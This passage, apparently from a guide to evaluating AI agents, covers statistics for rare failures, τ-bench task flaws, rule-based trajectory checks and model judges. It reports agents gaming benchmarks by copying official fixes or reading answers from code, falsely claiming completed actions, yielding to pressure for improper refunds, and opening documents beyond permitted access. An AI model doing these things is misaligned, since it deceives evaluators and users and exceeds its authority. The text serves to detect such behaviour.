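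To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the probability of finding no cases must be below 0.05 when p = 0.05. This takes 59 runs for a reader who catches every case and 119 for a scanner that misses half of them. For a harmful act that occurs once in a thousand runs, the numbers rise to about 3,000 and 6,000. Few evaluations are that large, so finding nothing usually doesn't rule out rare disasters.

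### Relating labels to outcomes

Suppose an evaluator labels 200 runs for a behaviour such as repeating a failed tool call without changing it. The behaviour appears in 50 runs, and 20 of these succeed. Of the other 150 runs, 105 succeed.

Kirgis and colleagues advise first comparing how common the behaviour is in successful and failed runs. Here it appears in 20 of 125 successes (16%) and 30 of 75 failures (40%). This comparison can settle some questions. For example, if nearly all cheating attempts occur in failed runs, cheating has not inflated the score much.

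The risk ratio compares success rates with and without the behaviour:

(20 / 50) / (105 / 150) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

Runs with the behaviour succeed 57% as often as runs without it. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 40% to 82%. The interval will usually be wider in practice, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way.

Some papers report odds ratios, which look more dramatic. The odds of success here are 20 to 30 with the behaviour and 105 to 45 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.67 / 2.33, or 0.29. In τ-bench's airline test, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 had an odds ratio of 0.04 for each extra or missing write, compared with the expected solution, and 0.81 for each extra or missing read. This is good evidence that mistakes in writes deserve the most scrutiny, though the ratio for writes partly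 reflects the grading rule. τ-bench grades the final database, so an extra or missing write nearly always means failure.

Labelling mistakes distort these ratios. Suppose the scanner in the 200-run example misses a fifth of the runs that show the behaviour and wrongly flags a fifth of those that don't, whether or not the run succeeded. It then flags 70 runs, of which 37 succeed, and leaves 130 unflagged, of which 88 succeed. The ratio becomes 0.53 / 0.68, or 0.78, which makes a substantial difference look modest.

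Even with perfect labels, 0.57 is not the effect of the behaviour. The tasks may differ in difficulty:

| Tasks | Successes with the behaviour | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12 of 40 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Easy | 8 of 10 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| All | 20 of 50 (40%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |

These figures add up to the same totals, but repeating failed calls makes no difference to success on either hard or easy tasks. Agents repeat failed calls more often on hard tasks, which they would mostly fail anyway. Getting stuck can also cause the repetition, since a stuck agent has more failed calls to repeat.

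Comparing runs of the same task controls for differences in difficulty between tasks. Regression can adjust for the task and model together if there are enough runs. Neither method rules out every other explanation, so Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. For example, an evaluator could have the scaffold block repeated calls in a random half of the runs and compare the success rates.

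### The τ-bench airline review

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to 13 models on τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all used the same simple scaffold. In their review, the researchers asked whether the scores understated what the agents could do and whether a good score meant an agent was ready for real customers.

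For the first question, they looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks where stronger models did worse than weaker ones. They used these to write a rubric, then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy, the run and the answer key and had them apply the rubric in Docent. A failed run pointed to a faulty task if the agent had followed the written policy and reasonably done what the customer asked, and if a problem with the answer key best explained the failure. The key might contradict the policy, contradict the database or depend on one reading of an ambiguous request. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

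They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty:

- In nine, the answer key broke the airline's own policy. One required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, which the policy allows only after a change or cancellation. The customer wanted neither, as Cuadron and colleagues had already pointed out.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a customer who doesn't want to "waste" a certificate, with no explanation of what that means.
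- Eight had database or grading errors, including a wrong date of birth, a reservation already in the past and an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, agents passed all five runs on 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and on 10 of the remaining 25, so only 0.4 of the tasks they passed were faulty. The removal therefore halved the number of tasks while barely changing the number passed.

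The new figure is fairer to the agents, but it depends on who decides which tasks are faulty. Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, had independently flagged 24 tasks, of which 20 were among the 25, so the two teams disagreed about nine of the 50. The search also started from tasks that agents failed, and the rubric ignored successful runs. It was therefore much better at finding tasks where good work fails than tasks where bad work passes, which would lower scores if fixed.

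The model judges were useful but couldn't have done the review alone. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers considered flawed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Deleting everything GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 tasks that the researchers considered sound. The researchers had the models' suggestions when they made their own decisions, which may have increased their agreement with the models. Sierra's corrections in *τ³-Bench* drew especially on Amazon's work.

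For the second question, Kirgis and colleagues used 13 of the remaining 25 tasks, in which the simulated customer is instructed to press for something the policy forbids. A model judge looked for runs where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Violations without such pressure didn't count. Persuasion resistance is one minus the share of runs where the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

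An airline choosing between those two models would want to know this, because real customers soon learn which arguments work. But thirteen tasks are too few to distinguish models that resist persuasion about equally well, and a simulated customer may be more or less persuasive than a real one.

### Searching for benchmark flaws automatically

Mohl and colleagues tested whether scanners could find faulty tasks across many benchmarks. They wrote Inspect Scout scanners for four flaws: answers the agent could find without doing the task, broken tools, unclear answer formats and answers that are easy to guess. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each run from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result), and a score of 2 or 3 counted as a flag. People then graded a sample of runs from benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench and τ²-bench.

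| Flaw | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Sonnet 4.6 | Found by either | Share of either's flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
| Guessable answer | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

The estimates are rough. The estimates for broken tools are based on only ten confirmed cases, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 74% runs from 42% to 100%. The graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made the scanners look better than they are.

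Still, the scanners found real faults that a small random sample might have missed. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels on a graph. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting code without running the scripts. Other CORE-Bench tasks accepted "blue" but rejected "light blue". On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the software's history and copied it, including the comments.

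Many false alarms came from misinterpreting the benchmark's purpose. GPT-5.4 often reported missing software in CORE-Bench as a broken tool, although installing it is part of the task. In a τ²-bench run, the simulated customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the service agent gave the order number. GPT-5.4 confused the two roles and reported a leak of information the agent should have looked up, giving it the highest severity grade. Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader judged the conversation to be ordinary. The scanner's developers had not tried it on customer conversations before the final test, so anyone who uses a scanner on a new kind of task needs to validate it again.

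Some faults, such as a bug in the scoring code, never appear in a trajectory. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, which has language models compare a benchmark's instructions, solutions and grading code, and can add agents' runs as evidence. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible. An audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. Mohl and colleagues report that one model found 83.3% of the known ScienceAgentBench faults without full trajectories and 91.7% with them.

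Repairing faulty tasks can change scores considerably. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of command-line work, changed 28 tasks in a version released in May 2026. The instructions for one task had called for a query in one database language, but its grader was written for another. Every task has now been solved by at least one agent, including several that no agent had solved before.

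## Checks that need no judge

A program can answer many questions about a run without a person or a model reading it. Running the program costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time for the same record, so the grader can't cause a change in an agent's score from one version to the next.

### Valid calls

The simplest program checks each call separately, confirming that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right names and types. Even this finds faults in small models. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, tested Qwen models on 200 tasks in business data and music search. The smaller model made 18% of its calls to tools that didn't exist when reasoning was switched off, compared with 3% when it was on.

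A call can also have the right form but contain an invented value. To catch this, a program collects every value in the request and the earlier tool responses, then flags any argument that isn't among them. In the flight change, the booking code comes from the customer and flight 164 from the search, so both pass. The program would flag a call for flight 146. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built this rule into a simulated refund desk, where it caught all 50 calls with an invented product code. Values that the agent has to calculate, such as a total, need a separate rule.

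### Comparison with a reference sequence

Many tests store a reference, the sequence of calls a correct run is expected to make. Suppose the reference is A B C D and the agent's run is A C B D E.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Same calls in the same order? | Fail |
| Precision | 4 of the 5 tools in the run are in the reference | 0.80 |
| Recall | 4 of the 4 tools in the reference are in the run | 1.00 |
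| F1 | 2 × 0.80 × 1.00 / (0.80 + 1.00) | 0.89 |
| Longest common subsequence | 3 calls / 5, the length of the longer sequence | 0.60 |

Precision, recall and F1 ignore order. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both sequences, even if other calls come between them. In this example, it is A B D or A C D.

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies measures of this kind to 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools from public services. Some references are chains in which each call needs the previous call's result, and others are sets of independent calls that the agent may make in any order. Its exact-match measure compares only tool names, its inclusion measure is the recall in the table above, and another measure checks the arguments.

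When requests called for independent tools and spelled out what was needed, Claude 4 matched the reference exactly 84.6% of the time. This fell to 44.5% when the same requests were indirect, such as a wish for hotels with a "good record". Claude 3.7 matched only 13.5% of the indirect requests but found 55.4% of the required tools on average, so it usually left out some of them rather than misunderstanding the whole request, which a score for the final answer would not have shown.

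These figures mostly measure planning. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) notes that in this benchmark a model mainly predicts all its calls at once, given every tool description. An agent that reads each response before choosing its next call may do better or worse.

### Required order

Whether swapping B and C matters depends on what they do. In the flight change, the agent looks up the booking (A), fetches the policy (B), searches for flights (C), changes the booking (D) and looks it up again to confirm the change (E). It can fetch the policy and search for flights in either order. At a refund desk, the agent looks up the order (A), verifies the customer's identity (B), issues the refund (C), sends a receipt (D) and looks up the order again (E). In the run A C B D E, it issues the refund before verifying the customer's identity.

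Both runs have an F1 of 0.89 and a subsequence score of 0.60. A refund agent that made all four calls in the right order and then three needless look-ups would score lower on both, with an F1 of 0.73 and a subsequence score of 0.57 (4/7). Ranking agents by similarity would therefore place it below the agent that paid first.

Weighting the differences between tool sequences helps a little. When Keren and colleagues grouped sequences by ordinary edit distance, the method put sequences with important differences in the same group. They then set the cost of replacing one tool with another at 0.33 if the two do similar jobs, 0.66 if both are reads or both are writes, and 1 otherwise. These costs distinguish a look-up from a refund, but they don't specify which must come first.

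An order rule can require every refund to follow a successful identity check on the same customer. The refund run fails this rule, and the flight run passes because no rule connects its two look-ups. The rule needs the words "successful" and "same customer" because a program that compared only tool names would accept a failed check or a check on a different customer.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). For example, G(search → F cite) means that a citation must eventually follow every search. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

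1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules)

If the identity rule has a weight of 1 out of 10, a run that breaks only that rule still scores 0.9, which is another reason to count serious rules separately.

Software can enforce some of these rules while the agent is working, for example by blocking a refund when no identity check has taken place. But if a rule says that every opened file must eventually be closed, the software can't tell whether the agent has broken it until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models with software that blocked a forbidden call and gave a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Compliance improved for five of the seven.

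Language models are a poor substitute for code for checking the order of events. In experiments with artificial traces, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that models judged order less accurately as the distance between the relevant events and the number of rules increased.

### State before and after

A program can also compare only the final database with the correct one, as τ-bench does. Both orders of look-ups in the flight change then pass without anyone having to list them.

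The comparison should cover the whole database, because checking only the customer's booking will miss another booking that the agent changed by mistake. The comparison also has to ignore fields that differ between correct runs, such as timestamps and automatically generated reference numbers.

State comparison misses broken procedures, like run B's unauthorised charge, and damage that the agent later repairs. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and then restores it, the final database may be correct even though another customer has received a cancellation notice. Detecting this requires checking the state during the run.

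### Prefix executability

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks every tool call against the state at the moment the agent made it. A call is executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its definition, the tool's explicit preconditions hold, and any values taken from earlier steps exist and have the right type. A prefix is the run up to a given step, and it is executable if every call in it is. One invalid call therefore makes every prefix that contains it non-executable, even if the agent recovers.

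In one example, an agent has to delete a contact. It first gives the phone number where the tool requires the contact's internal identifier, so the call fails. The agent then searches by phone number, finds the identifier and deletes the contact. The final state is correct, but no prefix is executable because the first error occurs at step 1.

Rezaeian and colleagues ran three models on 564 tasks: 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, 200 from ToolSandbox and all 164 airline and shop tasks in τ³-bench. Each model worked in four ways, for a total of 6,768 runs. It could act step by step, write a plan without having to follow it, use the plan to direct its actions, or do so only after another model call had checked the plan. The scoring itself used no model. These are the results on the Berkeley tasks:

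| Method | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: fully executable | Llama 4: success | Llama 4: fully executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 61% | 69% | 27% | 37% |
| Optional plan | 78% | 78% | 56% | 60% |
| Unchecked plan | 94% | 47% | 74% | 5% |
| Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 79% | 88% |

GPT-5.4 ultimately succeeded equally often with a checked or an unchecked plan, but more than half of its runs with the unchecked plan included a call that could not work. Llama 4 succeeded 148 times with an unchecked plan, and 138 of those successes came after an invalid call.

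How much this matters depends on the tools. The rejected deletion changed nothing, and competent agents normally read an error message and correct the call. The same habit is more worrying when calls cost money or a failed call can leave a task half done. The results were also less striking on τ³-bench, where GPT-5.4's runs were fully executable 93% to 95% of the time with all four methods, and checking the plan brought no consistent benefit.

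A run can be bad even if every call in it is executable. For example, the airline agent that charged $45 without asking made only valid calls, all of which the booking system accepted. Prefix executability measures only whether the software could carry out the agent's calls, so order rules are needed to determine whether the agent should have made them.

### What the agent was allowed to see

An agent can reach a true answer in a way that makes the answer wrong to give. It might use a document that the employee it is working for has no right to read, or report that no accident review exists after searching only one of the places where it could be. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it matches the expected answer but the agent reached it from evidence that breaks the task's rules on access, time or required searching.

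To detect this, a program needs the access rules, the date of every document and a list of the places the agent must search. It compares these with the documents the agent searched for, opened and cited. Flynt's test simulates a company with 72 people, nine systems such as email and Slack, and 22,530 events over 60 days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96 questions of three kinds: what a particular person could have known on a given date, whether one event caused another, and whether something had failed to happen.

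One question was whether anyone had created a certain page on 2 March. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered no, fluently and with citations. Given only the question and the reply, Kimi-K2.6 rated the answer 0.9 and ChatGPT-5.5 rated it 0.85. GroundEval gave it 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory. In another case, the agent opened meeting transcripts that the employee's role did not permit, and GroundEval counted seven violations.

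The final answer was wrong in all three cases that Flynt describes in detail, so an ordinary answer key would have caught them too. The cases show that a plausible reply can fool a judge who sees nothing else, and that the record of the run can help explain a wrong answer. We can't learn from them how often a right answer rests on forbidden or missing evidence, and Flynt gives no count.

Indirect evidence suggests that it could happen often. On the questions about things that had failed to happen, the model's average answer score was 0.487 with no documents and 0.359 when it could search. Flynt describes the higher figure as close to chance. An agent can therefore get many of these questions right without looking, and only the record of its searches can show whether it guessed.

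### Valid routes that rules reject

The main weakness of fixed rules is that they reject good routes their author did not foresee. They can also miss faults. In Mohammadi's refund desk, a script produced 100 correct runs, and a program then inserted single faults to make 300 faulty ones. Eight rules about arguments, order, amounts and the like caught 200 of the 300 with no false alarms. The faults they missed included 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

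Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule that required the script's exact sequence. It caught all 50, and it still raised no false alarms because all the correct runs followed that script. But when a language model handled 60 cases itself, the rule rejected 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks. Most of the 27 had handed the case to a person more than once, and 17 had done so without the eligibility check. A looser version that allowed extra calls still rejected those 17. The written procedure requires the check before any money moves, and handing a case to a person moves none, so at least some of these runs look legitimate.

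The TRAJECT-Bench results support the same conclusion. On indirect requests, GPT-5 mini gave the right answer 38.0% of the time but matched the reference tools only 15.5% of the time, so at least 22.5% of the requests ended in a right answer without a match. In some of these runs the model may have used other suitable tools, and in others it may have been able to answer without them. These mismatches occurred even though He et al. had removed tools with duplicate functions to make matching unambiguous, which a company can seldom do with its own software.

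An evaluator can store several references and score each run against the closest one. This works when a task has two or three distinct solutions, but five independent look-ups can be made in 120 different orders. A partial order avoids listing every sequence by recording only which steps must come before others. For the flight change, it would require the policy look-up and the search to come before the write, in either order. The evaluator should also allow some arguments to vary. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the number of search results, which can differ between equally good runs.

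Constraints go further and drop the expected route altogether. GroundEval's rules specify what the agent must check and what it may not use, and accept any path within those limits. The software drafts the rules from an observed run, and a person corrects them. A draft based on one run will omit any check that run didn't need, so Flynt recommends using a representative batch of runs. Whatever form the rules take, whoever writes them should test them on real agents' runs and read the rejected runs.

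### When to use a judge

Sharma and colleagues suggest separating rules that code can check exactly from those that depend on meaning. An evaluator should use code whenever the calls, responses and database contain everything needed to decide, and a judge when the decision requires interpreting language or assessing a route that no rule covers. For example, a program can confirm that the agent told the customer "$45" before making the change, but it can't reliably decide whether "fine, if that's all there is" counts as consent.

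Many questions need both a judge and a program. Fifty of Mohammadi's faulty runs ended with an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription, and the eight rules missed all of them because none of them checked the reply. A judge can identify the actions the agent claims to have taken, and a program can then look for the matching tool calls.

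## How to build a trajectory judge

In the simplest trajectory judge, a model receives the task and the record of the run in a single prompt and judges whether the agent succeeded. More elaborate judges divide the work among dozens of model calls, and some use tools to check the result directly. Researchers developed most of these designs for agents that operate websites and computers through the screen, so the judges mainly examine screenshots. For an agent that calls tools directly, like the one at the invented airline, the judge examines the tool responses instead.

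### What the judge reads

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with experts' verdicts on 1,302 web agent runs. The paper's own judge uses a single prompt containing the agent's actions, its reasoning and the final page, shown as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements). The best version used GPT-4o and the tree. Its precision was 69.8%, meaning that experts agreed with 69.8% of its success verdicts, and no other model-based judge had higher precision.

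The judge made some of these mistakes by accepting what the agent said. In one run, the agent tried several times to filter a list, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described it as purchased.

Giving the judge more input doesn't reliably help. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision was 64.5% with the screenshot, 61.5% with the tree and 62.1% with both.

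An earlier judge, from *WebVoyager* (2024), reads the agent's final answer and its last few screenshots, but not the list of its actions. On 300 tasks, it agreed with people 75.3% of the time when it saw one screenshot and 85.3% when it saw them all. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.51 to 0.70. Those agents could take at most 15 steps, but OpenAI's Operator, a later web agent, often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that this judge agreed with people less as Operator's runs got longer, because the many images overloaded the model. A judge that saw only the final screenshot also did worse on longer runs, because it missed what happened earlier.

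Their alternative, WebJudge, selects the screenshots first:

1. A model lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only those above a threshold go forward.
3. It decides whether the run succeeded, using the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions.

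With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's method. It reached 82.0% precision on the runs from Lù and colleagues, well above their best judge's, but it rejected many runs that the experts had passed.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because false claims there often misled WebVoyager's judge. But a judge that doesn't read the answer can't detect when something is missing from it. In one run, an agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave the list to the user. It is safer to include the answer and have the judge treat it as a claim to check.

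A judge may also favor agents built on the same model as itself. In *WebVoyager*, three models judged agents built on the same three models, and each gave its own agent the highest success rate. Claude 3 Opus passed 61.6% of its own agent's runs, while the other two judges passed 52.8% and 55.4%. Xue and colleagues expect less of this bias when a judge relies mainly on screenshots, which the agent did not write. Evaluators comparing agents can check whether the ranking changes with a different judge.

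### Writing a rubric

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed mainly at Microsoft, is one of the most fully documented designs. It consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. It works in this order:

1. Write a rubric from the task alone, with a maximum number of points for each criterion.
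2. Score the criteria provisionally from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
3. Score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. Select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and extract evidence from them.
5. Decide which conditional criteria apply, and correct any assumption in the rubric that proved false.
6. Score the criteria again using the evidence.
7. Look for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate.
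8. Decide whether the user's goal was achieved.

A final step classifies the failures and locates them in the run.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the judge's improvement during development. One common fault was invented criteria. In one task, the user asks for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then for songs on Spotify by any of its performers. An early rubric also asked for ticket prices and links, which the user hadn't requested:

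| Criterion | Early rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event details | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ticket price | 0 of 1 | – |
| Link to the event | 0 of 1 | – |
| List of performers | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Search for a performer on Spotify | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Song titles | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Spotify links | 0 of 1 | – |
| Total | 5 of 9 (0.56) | 5 of 6 (0.83) |

In the study's experiments, a process score of 0.8 or more counts as a success, so the invented criteria turned a pass into a failure.

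The opposite fault appeared when one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run. The model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. The Universal Verifier therefore writes the rubric before it receives the run. The same rubric can then be used for every run of a task, so variation between rubrics doesn't affect comparisons between agents.

### Calculating the process score

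The process score counts only the criteria that apply:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / maximum points on applicable criteria

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest direct flight from Leeds to Dublin on 4 May and report its price and baggage allowance. If there is no direct flight, the agent should report the shortest connection instead. There are several direct flights. The agent searches correctly but overlooks the cheapest, then accurately reports the details of the one it chose.

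| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Search for the right route and date | 3 of 3 |
| Choose the cheapest direct flight | 0 of 3 |
| Report the chosen flight's price and baggage allowance | 2 of 2 |
| If there is no direct flight, report the shortest connection | Does not apply (worth 2) |

The score is (3 + 0 + 2) / (3 + 3 + 2) = 5/8, or 0.63. Including the last criterion would give 5/10, or 0.50, and penalise the agent for leaving out an unnecessary connection.

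The agent gets full marks for the third criterion, even though it reported the wrong flight, because it has already lost three points for choosing that flight. Deducting the two points for reporting it as well would lower the score to 3/8, or 0.38, for a single mistake. The Universal Verifier avoids this by checking whether each action was reasonable given what the agent knew at that step. In a real run, an agent had to find who had the longest surname across two boy bands and look up his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

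The score still depends on how many points the model assigns to each criterion. If choosing the cheapest flight were worth six points instead of three, the same run would score 5/11, or 0.45. Scores are therefore more useful for comparing runs under one rubric than for comparing tasks.

### Finding evidence in a long run

The Universal Verifier finds the relevant parts of a long run by scoring each screenshot against every criterion, using one model call per screenshot. It then selects the highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion, so even a requirement that the agent dealt with in a single step gets its own evidence. It breaks ties in favor of the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state.

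The same method would work for the airline agent's messages and tool responses. To check the criterion "the customer agreed to the cost before the change", the judge needs the offer, the customer's reply and the tool call that made the change, each with its step number.

The judge scores the rubric twice, first without screenshots and then with them. A model that sees everything together may use the screenshots to fill gaps in the agent's account. A difference between the two scores can reveal an unsupported claim. In one run, the agent had to summarise an image-captioning model's performance. It reported an improvement of 6.2%, but the page it had opened showed 2.8%. When a claim conflicts with a screenshot, the judge goes by the screenshot.

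Missing evidence is harder to interpret. Rosset and colleagues tell the judge to penalise an agent that names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions, even if no screenshot contradicts the answer. But if an agent has looked through a business's website and found no booking page, they tell the judge to accept its report that online booking isn't available as a reasonable conclusion.

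### Separating process from outcome

An agent can work well and still fail because a website is down, a product is out of stock or a login page blocks it. The Universal Verifier deducts process points for avoidable mistakes but not for obstacles like these.

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login page blocked the agent, which clearly reported it | Success | Failure |
| The agent got past an obstacle by using another source, and delivered the right result | Success | Success |
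| The agent chose the wrong product | Points deducted | Failure if it affects the goal |
| The agent used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake | Points deducted | Failure |
| The agent added something to the cart that nobody requested | Points deducted | Failure |

An agent that stops at a real obstacle and reports it gets full marks, but giving up after a single failed attempt counts as an avoidable mistake. The judge has to decide whether another attempt might have worked, which isn't always clear.

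Side effects need a separate search because a rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong. In one task, the user wanted to compare Amazon's and AutoZone's delivery times for a coolant sensor. The agent put the sensor in the shopping cart, which no criterion about delivery times would have caught. A judge may detect side effects poorly if a single prompt asks about everything at once. When Lù and colleagues had GPT-4o mini report side effects in the same response as its verdict on success, only about 7% of those it reported were real. GPT-4o mini is small and now old, so this figure is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

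The judge scores the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that this user would accept $5.95 rounded to $6, or a restaurant table booked through a different website than requested, but not an unrequested warranty. Other experts may apply a different standard. One of the Rosset team's experts reviewed 30 runs that Lù and colleagues had labelled as successes and considered eight of them failures.

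All this takes many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65:

- three to write the rubric, check that its criteria are independent and score them provisionally
- 47 to score the screenshots for relevance
- 10 to extract evidence from the selected screenshots
- five for the remaining steps.

WebJudge would need 49 calls for the same run, one for each screenshot plus two more, so most of the expense comes from looking at every screenshot. Many of the calls can run at the same time, and a cheaper model can score relevance. For steadier results, an evaluator can repeat the last three steps and take the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome. The extra structure seems to help, since the Universal Verifier agreed with people better than either simpler judge did, even when all three used GPT-5.2.

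### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge that only reads the record of a run can't detect what the record leaves out, however carefully it reads. For example, an agent may appear to edit a document but never save it, and the last screenshot may look the same either way. A judge with tools can open the file to check whether the edit was saved.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much this helps. Their benchmark has 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office documents. For all but the research tasks, they replay the agent's actions to restore the state it left behind, then let the judge explore. They score the judges' success verdicts by F1, the combined measure of precision and recall:

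| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | – |

Tools helped both models considerably, though GPT-5 mini with tools still did slightly worse than the stronger Gemini 3 Pro without them. The gains varied by task. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 45.1 to 76.3 on PowerPoint tasks, but only from 65.5 to 67.3 on database tasks. More rounds of tool use improved the results, and the first few rounds helped most.

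The judge still made many mistakes when it had access to the evidence. Even with tools, DeepSeek passed 57% of the failed database runs and 49% of the failed file runs. Most of its mistakes came from misreading a tool response or reasoning badly from correct evidence. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge found seven pairs of duplicates and noted that the agent had left one file from each pair behind. Its reasoning included the correct reading of the instruction, under which the run was a failure, but it passed the run because the agent's reading was "defensible and consistent".

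*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places stricter limits on how a judge may use what it finds. It explores the environment before writing the rubric. If the task is to save a note, for example, it first finds out where the app stores notes. It then checks each requirement by looking at the screen or reading files and databases, and its tools can't change anything.

In VeriCUA, every mandatory requirement must come from the instruction, and the exploration shows only where to look for evidence. This guards against rubrics that fit whatever the agent did, a problem that exploring first might otherwise bring back. Exploration is useful with unfamiliar software. On a set of scientific applications, automatically generated checking programs that skipped it sometimes looked in the wrong place.

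VeriCUA marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. An agent's statement that it has finished can suggest where to look but can't establish that a requirement is met. When VeriCUA has access to the environment, one reliable reading of stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met, but two separate checks must agree before VeriCUA marks it as unmet. The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

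In one Android task, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler judges passed the run, but VeriCUA counted the new files and failed it.

### What abstaining changes

Abstaining makes VeriCUA's verdicts more accurate, but leaves some runs without one. The published percentages for the 169 scientific software runs imply these counts, with the benchmark's own checker deciding which runs really succeeded:

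| | VeriCUA: success | VeriCUA: failure | VeriCUA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 real successes | 24 | 3 | 13 |
| 129 real failures | 7 | 85 | 37 |

VeriCUA was right in 109 of the 119 runs it decided, or 91.6%. Sun and colleagues also report an accuracy of 86.4% across all 169 runs, treating the 50 abstentions as fail verdicts. A judge that saw only the final screenshot scored 71.6%, and the generated programs scored 76.9%. However, most of these runs failed, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have scored 76.3%. The false positive rate, the share of real failures that a judge passes, is more informative. It was 5.4% for VeriCUA, 24.8% for the screenshot judge and 21.7% for the programs.

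How to treat the abstentions depends on the purpose. Someone collecting successful runs to train a model can discard them. Someone measuring the agent's success rate can count them as failures, which gives 31/169 (18%), or leave them out, which gives 31/119 (26%). The true rate is 40/169 (24%). Neither method is accurate in general, because agents may succeed more or less often in the runs that are hard to judge. Having people read the 50 undecided runs would settle most of the uncertainty.

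A judge abstains much less often when it can read stored data. On a set of Android tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could use only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly passed three of 41 failed runs in both cases.

The advantage is smaller when the judge has only a recording of the run. On 1,019 human-labelled recordings, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time and the single call 57.0%, but a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7%. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per recorded run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. With access to the Android environment, it needed only about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds.

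An evaluator who wants this kind of judge must plan for it before the runs start. The environment must stay as the agent left it, or the evaluator must save a copy. In a live booking system, for example, another customer could change the data before the judge checks it.

### Can an AI agent design the judge?

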